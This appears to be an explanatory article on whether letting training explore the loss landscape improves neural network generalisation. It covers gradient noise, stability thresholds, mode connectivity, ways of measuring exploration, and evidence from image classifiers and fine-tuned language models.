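# Exploring the loss landscape to improve generalisation in neural network training

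## Training as movement over a loss landscape

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An ordinary image classifier has millions of them, and a large language model has billions. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time so that the network's outputs on a set of examples come closer to the right answers. The rule that computes each change is called the optimizer. The weights at any moment are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so a training run traces a path through that space, and the path can end in many different places.

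The point where training ends matters because two runs can fit the training examples equally well but perform differently on new ones, which are what people who use the network care about. One proposed remedy is to let the optimizer cover more of the parameter space before it settles, which researchers call exploring the loss landscape. This proposal rests on three premises, which need some definitions to state precisely.

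### The loss and the update rule

The loss is a measure of error. For a training set of N examples it is an average:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here w stands for all the weights, f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output on example xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ penalises the difference between the output and the answer. The loss landscape is L seen as terrain, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Generalisation is how well the trained network does on data it did not train on. Researchers estimate it by computing the loss or the error rate on held-out examples. These are called the test loss and the test error.

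The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Full-batch gradient descent computes it from the whole training set and steps the opposite way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. With a million training examples, a single step of this kind takes a million gradient computations, so almost nobody trains large networks that way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of B examples. Call the estimate gₜ. Adding and subtracting the true gradient splits the SGD update into two parts:

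wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ) − η ξₜ, where ξₜ = gₜ − ∇L(wₜ)

The first part is the full-batch step. The second is the gradient noise ξₜ, which averages to zero and has covariance C(w)/B, where C(w) describes how much the gradients of single examples differ at w. Because C depends on w, the strength of the noise varies from place to place, and at any one place it is stronger in some directions than in others.

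To a first approximation, the overall strength of the noise depends on the ratio η/B. Each step adds a random displacement with variance η²C/B. Step length is proportional to η, so the weights need about 1/η steps to move a given distance downhill, and over those steps the variances add up to ηC/B. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) gives the noise strength as η(N/B − 1), which is nearly proportional to η/B for small batches and falls to zero when the batch is the whole training set. The approximation assumes small steps, and Huang and Deng (2026) add in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that it leaves out momentum and breaks down at large batch sizes, where the effects of finite step length outweigh the noise.

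Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones, mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + gₜ, and steps along the sum. On a steady slope the sum grows to 1/(1 − β) times the gradient, so the common setting β = 0.9 makes steps ten times longer. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) combines a running average of the gradient with a separate step size for each weight, which shrinks where that weight's gradients have recently been large. A variant, AdamW, also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Adam and AdamW were the usual choice for large models for about a decade. According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), the most capable language models whose developers name the optimizer now all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon. Muon, introduced in 2024, reshapes the momentum of each weight matrix before the step. The noise formulas above describe plain SGD and apply only loosely to these methods,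 which rescale the noise along with the gradient.

### Valleys, curvature and the stability threshold

The loss landscape of a network with only one weight would be a curve above a horizontal line. Such a curve might have a narrow valley on the left and a broad one on the right, with their floors at the same height and a hill between them. Each floor is a minimum, meaning that no small change to the weight lowers the loss. A valley's basin is the stretch of the line from which a ball that only rolls downhill, in tiny steps, comes to rest on that valley's floor. The loss barrier is the height of the hill above the floors. The curvature, which is the second derivative of the curve, is the rate at which the slope steepens away from a floor. If the curvature is 20 in the narrow valley and 1 in the broad one, then half a unit from the floor the loss has risen by 2.5 in the narrow valley and by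 0.125 in the broad one.

For a network with millions of weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are directions whose curvatures contribute independently to the change in loss, and its eigenvalues are those curvatures. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, and a minimum is flat when its sharpness is low.

A drawing of the loss landscape as hills and valleys misleads in two ways. First, the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, so the loss barely changes in most directions around a solution, and in very large networks the lowest-loss solutions form connected sets instead of isolated points. Second, as Huang and Deng describe, when the loss rises along the straight line between two solutions, a curved path along which the loss stays low often connects them. A basin in many dimensions is therefore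 the region from which gradient descent with small steps and no noise leads to the same connected set of low-loss solutions. In practice, experimenters usually decide whether two solutions share a basin by checking for a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them.

Curvature limits the step length that a valley can hold. Close to a minimum a smooth loss looks like a parabola, so put the minimum at w = 0 and call the curvature a:

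L(w) = ½aw², so ∇L(w) = aw

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηawₜ = (1 − ηa)wₜ

|1 − ηa| < 1 exactly when 0 < a < 2/η

When the curvature exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the floor and lands farther away on the other side. In the narrow valley, with a = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the weight's displacement from the floor by −0.8 at each step, so the weight converges to the floor. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is about six times as far away as at the start. Both learning rates are well within the stable range for the broad valley.

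*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example with both curvatures in a single two-dimensional bowl. The weights evolve independently along each eigenvector, so at η = 0.11 they converge along the shallow direction and diverge along the steep one. The threshold concerns the largest eigenvalue because one unstable direction is enough to make gradient descent diverge. Momentum in the form given above raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9.

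A real loss is not a parabola, but a version of the threshold survives. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, writes the change in loss over one full-batch step d as an exact formula:

L(wₜ₊₁) − L(wₜ) = −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr)

where r is a weighted average of the curvature met along the step. The loss falls when r is below 2/η and rises when r is above it.

Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle in a minimum sharper than 2/η, so a larger learning rate rules out more minima. This threshold does not determine whether the weights then cross a barrier into another basin, which counts as exploration, or move along the same valley to a broader stretch, which does not. It also gives no information about test performance, and Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

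The learning rate η thus affects both the noise scale η/B and the stability threshold 2/η, so an experiment that changes only the learning rate changes both. Doubling η and the batch size B together leaves the noise scale unchanged but halves the largest curvature at which training is stable.

### The argument for exploration

Researchers have put the case for exploration in several vocabularies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, borrow theirs from physics: noise moves the weights from valley to valley early in training, with a bias towards flatter valleys, until the hopping freezes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Landscapes for Better Minima along Valleys*, build an optimizer on a similar rationale, one that keeps moving along a valley after it has reached a minimum, in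 search of a lower and flatter one. Without the particular mechanisms, the argument runs:

1. Solutions with equal training loss differ in how well they do on new data.
2. An optimizer can move between such solutions, from one basin to another, during training.
3. That movement favours the solutions that generalise.

Therefore more movement between basins improves the result one should expect on new data.

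Premise 1 would be false if networks with the same training loss all had the same test loss, within measurement scatter, however different their weights. If bad solutions existed but ordinary training never came near them, the premise would be true, but exploration would not be needed to avoid them. Testing the premise requires comparing networks with equal training loss. Equal training accuracy is not enough, because two classifiers that both get every training example right can still have very different losses, perhaps only because one trained for longer.

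Premise 2 would be false if the starting weights, or the first small fraction of training steps, determined the final basin. It would also be false if the landscape had, for practical purposes, only one basin, because training would then have no other basin to move to.

The argument depends most on premise 3. An optimizer that moved among basins without bias would end in a random one, which on average would be no better than its starting basin unless the start was worse than typical. Something must therefore bias the movement towards basins that generalise better. The usual explanation is that training moves towards flat minima and that flat minima generalise better. Whether flatness predicts generalisation is disputed, and if it does not, the movement must favour some other property that does. The premise would be directly refuted if the basins a run reaches late did no better on new data,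 at matched training loss, than those it left.

The conclusion also assumes that the optimizer does not move too much. An optimizer that moves too freely never settles, and its training loss stays high. Steps spent exploring are also not spent reducing the loss. All three premises could hold for a moderate amount of movement while the conclusion failed for a larger amount. Even where the conclusion holds, it applies to the average over many runs, and any single run may do worse because of the movement.

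Gradient noise is one possible cause of movement between basins, but it is distinct from the movement itself. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise, can move the weights to another basin when its steps are too large for the one they are in. Momentum can carry the weights over a low ridge, and an engineer can deliberately raise the learning rate partway through training to move them. Strong noise, meanwhile, may only move the weights around within a single basin.

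Noise that shakes the weights within a single basin can still change the outcome, because it may affect where on the basin floor they come to rest. This is a case of implicit regularisation, a preference among equally well-fitting solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the stated loss. If small batches, which have stronger noise, produce better test results, the cause could be either exploration or implicit regularisation within one basin. Separating the two requires evidence about whether the basin changed.

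### One pass over the data, or many

The premises were first framed for networks that see every training example many times. Image classifiers, for example, commonly train for tens or hundreds of epochs, or passes over the training set. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this multi-pass training offline learning, and calls single-pass training, which sees each example once, online learning. Multi-pass training can drive the training loss far below the test loss, because the network can fit the peculiarities of examples it sees repeatedly. Many solutions then fit the training set equally well, and premise 1 is a claim about how they differ on unseen data.

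In single-pass training that tie-break disappears. The network has not seen a batch before training on it, so the loss on that batch, computed before the update, tests the network as fairly as held-out data would. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* that, for language models, the training loss and the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) both estimate the average loss over the whole source of the data. Two solutions with the same average loss do equally well on new data from that source, by definition, so premise 1, read literally, is false for single-pass training.

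The claim could instead be that some basins the optimizer can reach have a lower loss over the whole source than others. Exploration would then have to help by lowering that loss, since there would be no gap between training and test performance to close. Vyas and colleagues describe two ways noise might affect training. In the "fork in the road", runs with more and less noise move to different regions of the landscape and may end at different losses. On the "golden path", all runs roughly follow the route of noise-free descent, and noise only makes them follow it less steadily. The argument for exploration requires a fork in which the noisier runs reach the lower loss. Solutions with equal loss may still perform differently on data from another source, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

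Noise also has a slightly different meaning here. In a single pass, SGD estimates the gradient of the loss over the whole data distribution, which no finite batch gives exactly, so the noise-free comparison has to use very large batches of fresh examples.

Early language models were mostly trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026). That is changing as developers run short of fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, describe runs that repeat data by the number U of unique tokens (words or pieces of words) and the number R of epochs, so the model trains on R × U tokens in total. At R = 1 the training and held-out losses coincide. As R grows, the training loss can fall below the held-out loss. With enough repetition, according to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language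 Model Pretraining* (2026), the held-out loss can start to rise. A language model trained on enough repeated data is then in the same situation as the image classifier, where solutions with equal training loss perform differently on other data.

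## What counts as exploration and how it is measured

The second premise of the argument for exploration is that an optimizer can move from one basin to another during training. Testing this requires a definition of exploration that excludes other kinds of weight movement, and a measurement that works in millions of dimensions. Under the strict definition, a run has explored between two moments of training if noise-free descent in small steps, started from the weights at each moment, ends in two different basins. It doesn't matter how far the weights travelled or how large the run's noise and steps were. Researchers often use the word more loosely, for any run that travels far from its starting weights, so experiments on "exploration" do not all measure the same thing.

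### Movement that does and does not change the basin

Weights that bounce between the walls of a valley move a lot without exploring, because small-step descent from either wall would lead to the same floor. In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) looked for this bouncing by computing the loss on the whole training set at ten evenly spaced points between the weights before and after each update. If the loss falls and then rises between the two, the step has crossed the valley floor and landed on the opposite wall. They also tracked the angle between successive gradients. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, by full-batch gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After about fifteen steps, the loss fell and then rose along every update, and successive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions.

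Under SGD the weights still bounced, but successive gradients were less directly opposed, so the weights also moved along the valley. After 40 steps they were about 1.7 units from the start, against 1.4 for full-batch descent. Xing and colleagues counted a step as crossing a barrier if the loss somewhere on the straight line between its start and end was higher than at both points. For VGG-11 they found no crossings in epochs 1 and 10, five in epoch 25 and 13 in epoch 100, out of about 450 steps per epoch, and the late barriers were low. They propose that SGD travels high enough above the valley floor to pass over the bumps in it. Their evidence is that the lowest loss along each step's line rose and fell from step to step under SGD but fell smoothly under full-batch descent. These runs do not fit the common picture of noise pushing the weights over a hill.

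This evidence does not show whether the weights changed basin. The lowest point on a segment is the minimum along the line of a single step, and it can rise because the next step passes farther from the valley floor. The weights can also move from one basin to another over hundreds of steps without crossing a barrier within any single step. Descending from several points along the path would show whether the basin changed, but Xing and colleagues did not do that for these runs.

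Their measurements do separate two influences that the noise scale η/B merges. They define the height of the bouncing as

hₜ = ½[L(wₜ) + L(wₜ₊₁)] − L(w_min)

where w_min is the lowest of the sampled points between the two weight settings. In the first epoch of VGG-11 the average height was 0.0625 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0102 at 0.05. By epoch 25 the heights were 0.0104 and 0.0035. Changing the batch size changed the angle between successive gradients, which the learning rate hardly affected. On this account the learning rate sets the height at which the weights travel, and small batches supply the randomness that carries them along the valley. Raising both in proportion would then not leave training unchanged, except at small learning rates.

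Drift along a flat valley floor is harder to classify because curved low-loss paths join many solutions of a large network, so all of these solutions could count as one basin. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by treating a basin as a region in which the loss stays low along the straight line between any two solutions.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, give an experimental reason to treat two solutions as separate even when a path of low loss connects them. They trained image classifiers from different random starts and joined pairs of solutions by curved paths on which the loss stayed low. Sharpness rose steeply away from both ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and ran SGD, putting the weights back on the path every 15 steps. The weights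 moved back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly, and they moved faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates.

Noisy training can be very unlikely to follow a path even if the loss is level along it. For example, the loss L(x, y) = ½g(y)x² has a valley whose floor, x = 0, is level for every y. Noise of strength T makes x fluctuate around zero. Averaged over these fluctuations, y moves as if under a force −½T g′(y)/g(y), towards where the walls are less steep.

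The straight-line rule also has a drawback when the floor of the loss is curved. The loss L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. On the straight line between two points a quarter of the circle apart, the loss rises to 0.25, and between opposite points it rises to 1. Weights can therefore drift around the circle into what counts as another basin under the rule, without the loss ever rising. Here the line between drift and exploration depends on how high a barrier the experimenter tolerates. Trained networks may seldom drift that far unaided. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) steered a small network along directions of zero curvature until its internal representations had changed, then resumed SGD for 8,000 steps. The weights moved only a little, and the representations stayed as the steering had left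 them.

Some solutions that are far apart in weight space are copies that compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, so that f(x) = x. Swapping the two units, each with its incoming and outgoing weight, moves the weights by 4 units and leaves the function unchanged. Halfway along the straight line between the two solutions, all four weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input, so a high barrier separates two identical functions. A layer of n units has n! such orderings. ReLU layers also permit rescaling: since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, multiplying the weights into a unit by c and dividing the weights out of it by c does not change the output. A copy makes the same prediction on every input, so reaching it cannot improve generalisation. Basins that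 are copies of one another therefore have to count as one in the argument about exploration.

Jitter that disappears once the experimenter removes the noise is easier to classify. If small-step descent always leads back to the same place, as on the golden path that Vyas and colleagues describe, the run has not explored, however far the weights moved.

The weights can also move so violently that the network learns little. Xing and colleagues came close to this when they added random noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch gradient descent. The weights travelled much farther than under SGD, ending with norms of 369 and 443 at two noise levels, compared with 82 for SGD and 87 for plain full-batch descent. Both training loss and validation accuracy were worse than without the noise. Switching the noise off did not lower the loss, so by the strict definition these weights were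 not in a low-loss basin. A learning rate too large for the network to learn could have the same effect. It could also carry the weights through one basin after another, which would count as exploration but be useless, since the run would never settle.

### Distance travelled

The measure that takes the least compute is the distance from the starting weights, ‖wₜ − w₀‖, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in all the weights. It doesn't distinguish exploration from other movement. In many dimensions, a random walk of n steps of length s ends about s√n from where it began, so the distance grows even when the movement has no direction. Drift along a valley floor, swapped neurons and the runs with added noise all produce large distances without a useful change of basin. Bouncing between two valley walls produces a small distance, but so would a short hop over a low ridge, which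 does count as exploration.

### The barrier between two solutions

A more informative measure compares two finished networks by the highest loss on the straight line between them:

B(w₁, w₂) = max over α in [0, 1] of { L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αL(w₁) − (1 − α)L(w₂) }

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when noise stops affecting the outcome of training. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of batches and different random distortions of the images. They then measured classification error at 30 points on the line between the trained copies, and called the network stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

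At k = 0 only a small digit classifier was stable. For every other network, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20, a small classifier for CIFAR-10, became stable at step 2,000 of 63,000, and VGG-16 at step 1,000. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ResNet-50 became stable 20% of the way through training and Inception-v3 at 16%. ResNet-20 had already made most of its gain in accuracy when it became stable, with a test error of about 25%, compared with 90% for random guessing and 8.3% at the end of training. Copies made later have fewer steps left in which to separate, but the results were the same when Frankle and colleagues gave every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length run with the learning rate schedule restarted.

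Two details limit what these results show about exploration. First, the ImageNet figures use test error. On training error, which is closer to the landscape the optimizer moves over, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any k tested. Second, copies can be far apart even when the barrier between them is near zero. The final distance between stable ResNet-20 copies was more than half the distance a network travels over all of training, and it showed no distinct change at the step where stability began.

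Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 without the differing noise. They made one small change to one copy, then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight of a ResNet-20 at the start of training was enough to put a barrier between the final networks. The same kind of disturbance 0.5% of the way through training had a much smaller effect, and halfway through, only disturbances about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. Early training thus amplifies small differences by itself, so a barrier between copies with different batch orders does not show how much the continuing noise contributed. Later in training, a large enough disturbance may still move a network to a different basin, even when ordinary batch noise no longer can.

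Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the split-training experiment on ResNet-20 and on a deeper network with a hundred image classes. As in the original experiment, the loss barrier between the copies shrank quickly as they shared more of their training. However, sharpness still peaked partway along the line between them, even for later splits. Two copies can therefore have little or no loss barrier between them while the region between them still pushes noisy training away.

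Results from image classifiers don't always hold for language models. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on several text-classification tasks, the distance between two final networks had little or no correlation with the barrier between them, whereas in ResNet-20, an image classifier, the barrier rose with distance. More pretraining made some BERT models easier to divert, and OLMo, a family of open language models, showed the same tendency when fine-tuned on maths problems. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) describes language models branched from one shared training run so that they sit in a single basin, and cites the image-classifier results in support. The fine-tuning results are a reason to check, for each model, that the branches do share a basin.

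Much of the loss barrier between independently trained language models arises because the same network can be written in equivalent forms, for example with its neurons reordered. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-loss straight lines typically appear only between networks that shared their early training or that have been aligned, meaning that one was transformed into an equivalent copy closer to the other. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, aligned pairs of independently trained models from the open Pythia family. These models are transformers, which have many more symmetries than plain layered networks. For instance, one can reorder the attention heads, or multiply a head's query matrix by an invertible matrix M and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of M without changing the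 head's attention scores.

For the one-billion-weight Pythia models, the raw barrier was 4.60, so the typical probability given to the correct next token was about a hundred times lower at the top of the barrier than at the ends. After Li and Shen trained the transformations to lower the loss along the line, the barrier was 0.23, a factor of about 1.3. For the smallest models, with 14 million weights, the barrier fell from 9.89 to 0.86. The transformations don't change what each model computes, so the aligned barrier is an upper bound on the barrier that equivalent copies of the same model cannot explain. The barrier for OLMo-7B stayed much higher, either because the two models really differ or because the method missed a better alignment.

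A simpler alignment, which only minimises the distance between the two sets of weights, barely lowered the Pythia barriers and slightly raised them for the largest model. Kwok and colleagues used this method on their ResNet-20 copies, found no reduction in the barriers, and concluded that the copies differed in function. They may well be right, since copies from one starting point have little reason to reorder their neurons, but the Pythia results show that a failed alignment is weak evidence on its own.

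### Disagreement between predictions

Comparing what two networks predict, and not their weights, avoids the problem of copies altogether. The simplest version is the share of test examples that the two networks classify differently. Yang and colleagues use the overlap of their mistakes. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of test examples that each network misclassifies, the overlap, called the Jaccard similarity, is

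J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two networks that each make 100 mistakes and share 60 of them have J = 60/140, or about 0.43. Networks that are copies of one another have J = 1.

Both measures depend on accuracy. Frankle and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-20 networks from which they had removed most of the weights. The unstable pair had 11% error on 10,000 test images, so the two networks could disagree on at most 2,200 of them, and they disagreed on about 1,100. The stable pair had 8.5% error and disagreed on about 350 of a possible 1,700. Even after correcting for accuracy, disagreement fell from 50% to 21% of its maximum. Among the full networks, however, they found no relationship between disagreement and stability. Two solutions on one valley floor can make different predictions, while two in separate basins can share most of their mistakes because some images are ambiguous or mislabelled.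 Disagreement therefore measures a difference in function, which is what matters for generalisation, but does not show whether two networks are in the same basin.

*Flat oceans* (2026) combines the two approaches by comparing the outputs of every network on the straight line with the outputs of the two ends:

E(α) = ½(‖F_α − F_A‖ + ‖F_α − F_B‖)

Here F_α is the vector of outputs at position α on the line, and F_A and F_B are the outputs at its ends. A large value can indicate that the function changes between the ends even though the loss does not.

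### Branching a run

The branching test applies the strict definition directly. The experimenter saves the weights at several moments of a run, trains each copy without noise until it settles, and compares the endpoints. If the copies from steps 100 and 500 settle in different basins, the run changed basin between those steps, however far it moved. Yang and colleagues trained their copies with full-batch gradient descent and compared the endpoints by how much their mistakes overlapped. They defined the freezing time as the earliest moment after which all saved copies reach similar endpoints.

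In Frankle's experiment, both copies of the network continue training with noise, so it tests whether later noise can change the outcome. If large steps carried both copies into a new basin together, the loss barrier between them would stay at zero. Detecting the move would require a noise-free copy branched from an earlier point in training.

The learning rate has to be lowered as well as the noise removed, because full-batch gradient descent can itself leave a valley sharper than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes an experiment in which one full-batch run continues at its original learning rate while a copy, resumed from a checkpoint, switches to a lower one. The run has no randomness after its start and its only state is the weights, so any difference between the two branches comes from the lower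 rate. With momentum or Adam, the optimizer's state also includes running averages, and the experimenter has to decide whether the copy inherits them.

The test takes a lot of computation, since every step of each branch uses the whole training set. For classifiers, the endpoint also depends on when the experimenter stops. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs keep lowering the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), so the weights can grow indefinitely without reaching a minimum. In single-pass training, the very large batches used to approximate noise-free descent contain new data, so each branch also learns from that data as it descends. The result also depends on how the endpoints are compared. Judged by the barrier alone, two endpoints that are the same network with its hidden units reordered would look like two basins.

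### Spread over repeated runs

Repeating a run many times and measuring how far apart the final weights lie gives a single number for each training recipe. Yang and colleagues use

r = √⟨‖ŵ⁽ⁿ⁾ − ⟨ŵ⁽ⁿ⁾⟩‖²⟩

where ŵ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the endpoint of run n and the angle brackets average over runs. They start every run from the same weights, so the spread comes from the batches. It shows how many different places a recipe can reach, but not when the runs separated or whether any one of them moved between basins. If every run left a poor basin for the same better one, the spread would be small even though all of them had explored.

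When runs start from different weights, the spread of their endpoints also reflects the starting points and the order of the neurons. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on handwritten digits from 75 random starts per method and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. They compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature from past gradients. Their quasi-Newton method used the full training set, so it had no batch noise, yet its endpoints were more spread out and had larger weights. When they kept the weights from the point of lowest test loss (early stopping), the two methods did about equally well on test data. When training continued, the quasi-Newton method reached much lower training loss but overfitted in three of the four networks. A wide spread can therefore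 arise without batch noise and does not guarantee a better solution.

The table lists noise, step size, distance and change of basin for seven cases. Two cases, the swapped neurons and the one-weight landscape whose narrow valley has curvature 20, are constructed examples.

| Case | Gradient noise | Step size | Distance | Change of basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch descent on VGG-11 (Xing and colleagues) | None | Long enough to overshoot the floor | Short: 1.4 after 40 steps | None apparent |
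| Full-batch descent with added noise (Xing and colleagues) | None from batches, but strong artificial noise | Unchanged | Very long | Reached no low-loss basin |
| ResNet-20 copies split at step 2,000 (Frankle and colleagues) | Different in each copy | Ordinary | Long: copies end far apart | None caused by the noise |
| One weight altered at the start (Kwok and colleagues) | Identical in both copies | Ordinary | Tiny at first, larger by the end | Copies end on opposite sides of a barrier |
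| Two neurons swapped | None | No steps taken | 4 units | None: the function is the same |
| One-weight landscape at η = 0.11 | None | Above the narrow valley's threshold | Enough to cross the hill | Yes, if the weights settle in the broad valley |
| Early SGD on a digit classifier (Yang and colleagues) | Ordinary batch noise | Ordinary | Not used to decide | Yes, until the freezing time |

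## How common the good solutions are

The first premise of the argument for exploration is that solutions with equal training loss differ in how well they do on new data. Experimenters can confirm this by deliberately building bad solutions. It is harder to establish how much an optimizer needs to search. That depends on how much of the weight space the bad solutions occupy and whether ordinary training ever ends in one.

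### Bad solutions made on purpose

Ordinary training of an image classifier almost never yields a network that fits its training images perfectly and then fails on new ones. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, forced this outcome by "poisoning" the loss:

L(w) = (1 − β) · mean over training set of [−log p(x, y)] + β · mean over poison set of [−log(1 − p(x, y))]

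Here p(x, y) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y for example x. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is small only when the network misclassifies the poison examples, which come from the same source as the training set. The factor β is the poisoned share of each batch. A network with enough weights can drive both terms close to zero.

SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, suits the method because it includes 531,000 extra images that can serve as poison. A ResNet-18 trained normally on SVHN reached 97.1% test accuracy, and a poisoned one reached 28.2%. Both classified every training image correctly, and they had the same architecture, starting weights and training settings apart from β. Huang and colleagues also ran the poisoned optimizer on a toy problem with two classes of points, starting from the weights that SGD had reached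 after every tenth epoch. Each time it found a nearby solution with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. SGD without poisoning finished at 98.5% test accuracy.

Bad solutions therefore exist, and some lie close to the route that training takes. However, the poisoning pushed the optimizer strongly towards them, and ordinary training has no such push, so the experiment does not show how often a normal run would end in one.

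Huang and colleagues explain the rarity by volume. They took a minimum's basin to be the surrounding weights with a loss below 0.1, and measured the distance r(φ) from the minimum to the edge of this region in 3,000 random directions φ. In n dimensions the volume is

V = ωₙ · E[r(φ)ⁿ]

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and E is the average over directions. On SVHN the good basins came out larger than the bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. The number is less strange than it looks, because the radius enters to the power n. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 that the group trained on CIFAR-10, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume.

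The same exponent makes the estimate fragile, because when 3,000 radii are raised to such a power, the longest accounts for nearly the whole average. Longer directions that the sample missed may account for most of the true volume. Rescaling the weights can also change a volume without changing what the network computes, and Huang and colleagues leave open how to define a volume that rescaling does not affect. For these reasons, the figure is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

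Huang and colleagues also tested the idea by making the sensible solution narrow. They arranged red and blue points in rings. Networks consistently learned a circular boundary when the gap between the inner rings was wide. When the researchers narrowed the gap, SGD instead drew boundaries around individual red points and kept well away from the more numerous blue ones. A circular boundary would still have been correct, but it would have passed so close to the points that small changes in the weights would have made it misclassify some of them.

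### Ordinary runs that end in different places

Separate basins can also arise without poisoning, as in fine-tuned language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well by answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words, but this shortcut fails on pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". A diagnostic dataset of such pairs shows which models rely on the shortcut.

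Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models by the highest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line between them, using the loss on held-out data from the original source. The models fell into clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high ones between them. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to grammatical structure but tended to rely on a different shortcut based on shared phrases. Cluster membership predicted a model's results on the word-overlap test much better than sharpness did. Aligning the models' neurons made no difference, so the barriers probably did not arise from models being copies of each other with their neurons in a different order, although a better alignment may exist.

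The clusters also trapped some training runs. On a second task, recognising paraphrased questions, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted to the larger and better one as fine-tuning continued. Models deep inside either cluster moved further in, and longer training at the usual settings did not help them.

These results support premise 1 in a way that matters in practice, because the basin affected how a model handled unfamiliar data. They are weaker evidence about new data from the same source. The clusters also differed on such data, but the diagnostic tests do not measure this. The results count against premise 2 for ordinary fine-tuning, because most runs stayed in the same basin. Some improvement may be possible without leaving the basin. Partway along the line between two shortcut-reliant models, the loss on the word-overlap test was well below its value at either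 end, though accuracy did not improve as consistently.

The point where training ends seems to matter less for small image classifiers. Yu and Morozov's quasi-Newton method (L-BFGS) spread its solutions more widely than SGD did. They also measured the loss barriers between solutions along curved paths, each a straight line plus ten sine waves whose sizes they adjusted to keep the loss low. Over 300 random pairs of solutions from each method, SGD's solutions had lower barriers between them in three of the four networks. Among the L-BFGS solutions, overfitted ones had higher barriers between them than early-stopped ones in only two of the four networks, so overfitting did not reliably isolate them.

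The two optimizers thus reached different parts of the landscape but did about equally well with early stopping, so in these networks the stopping time had more effect than the region reached. Using the test set to choose the stopping point makes both optimizers look slightly better than they are.

### The claim that good basins fill the space

If good basins take up nearly all of the weight space, an optimizer will end in one without searching. Wu, Zhu and E (2017) made this argument in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*. By a basin they meant the set of starting weights from which noise-free descent reaches a given solution, not a region below a loss cutoff. They built bad solutions using wrongly labelled "attack" examples. When they trained normally from starting weights drawn in four different ways, with six runs each, they never ended in a bad solution. They concluded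 that a random starting point lies in a good basin with overwhelming probability.

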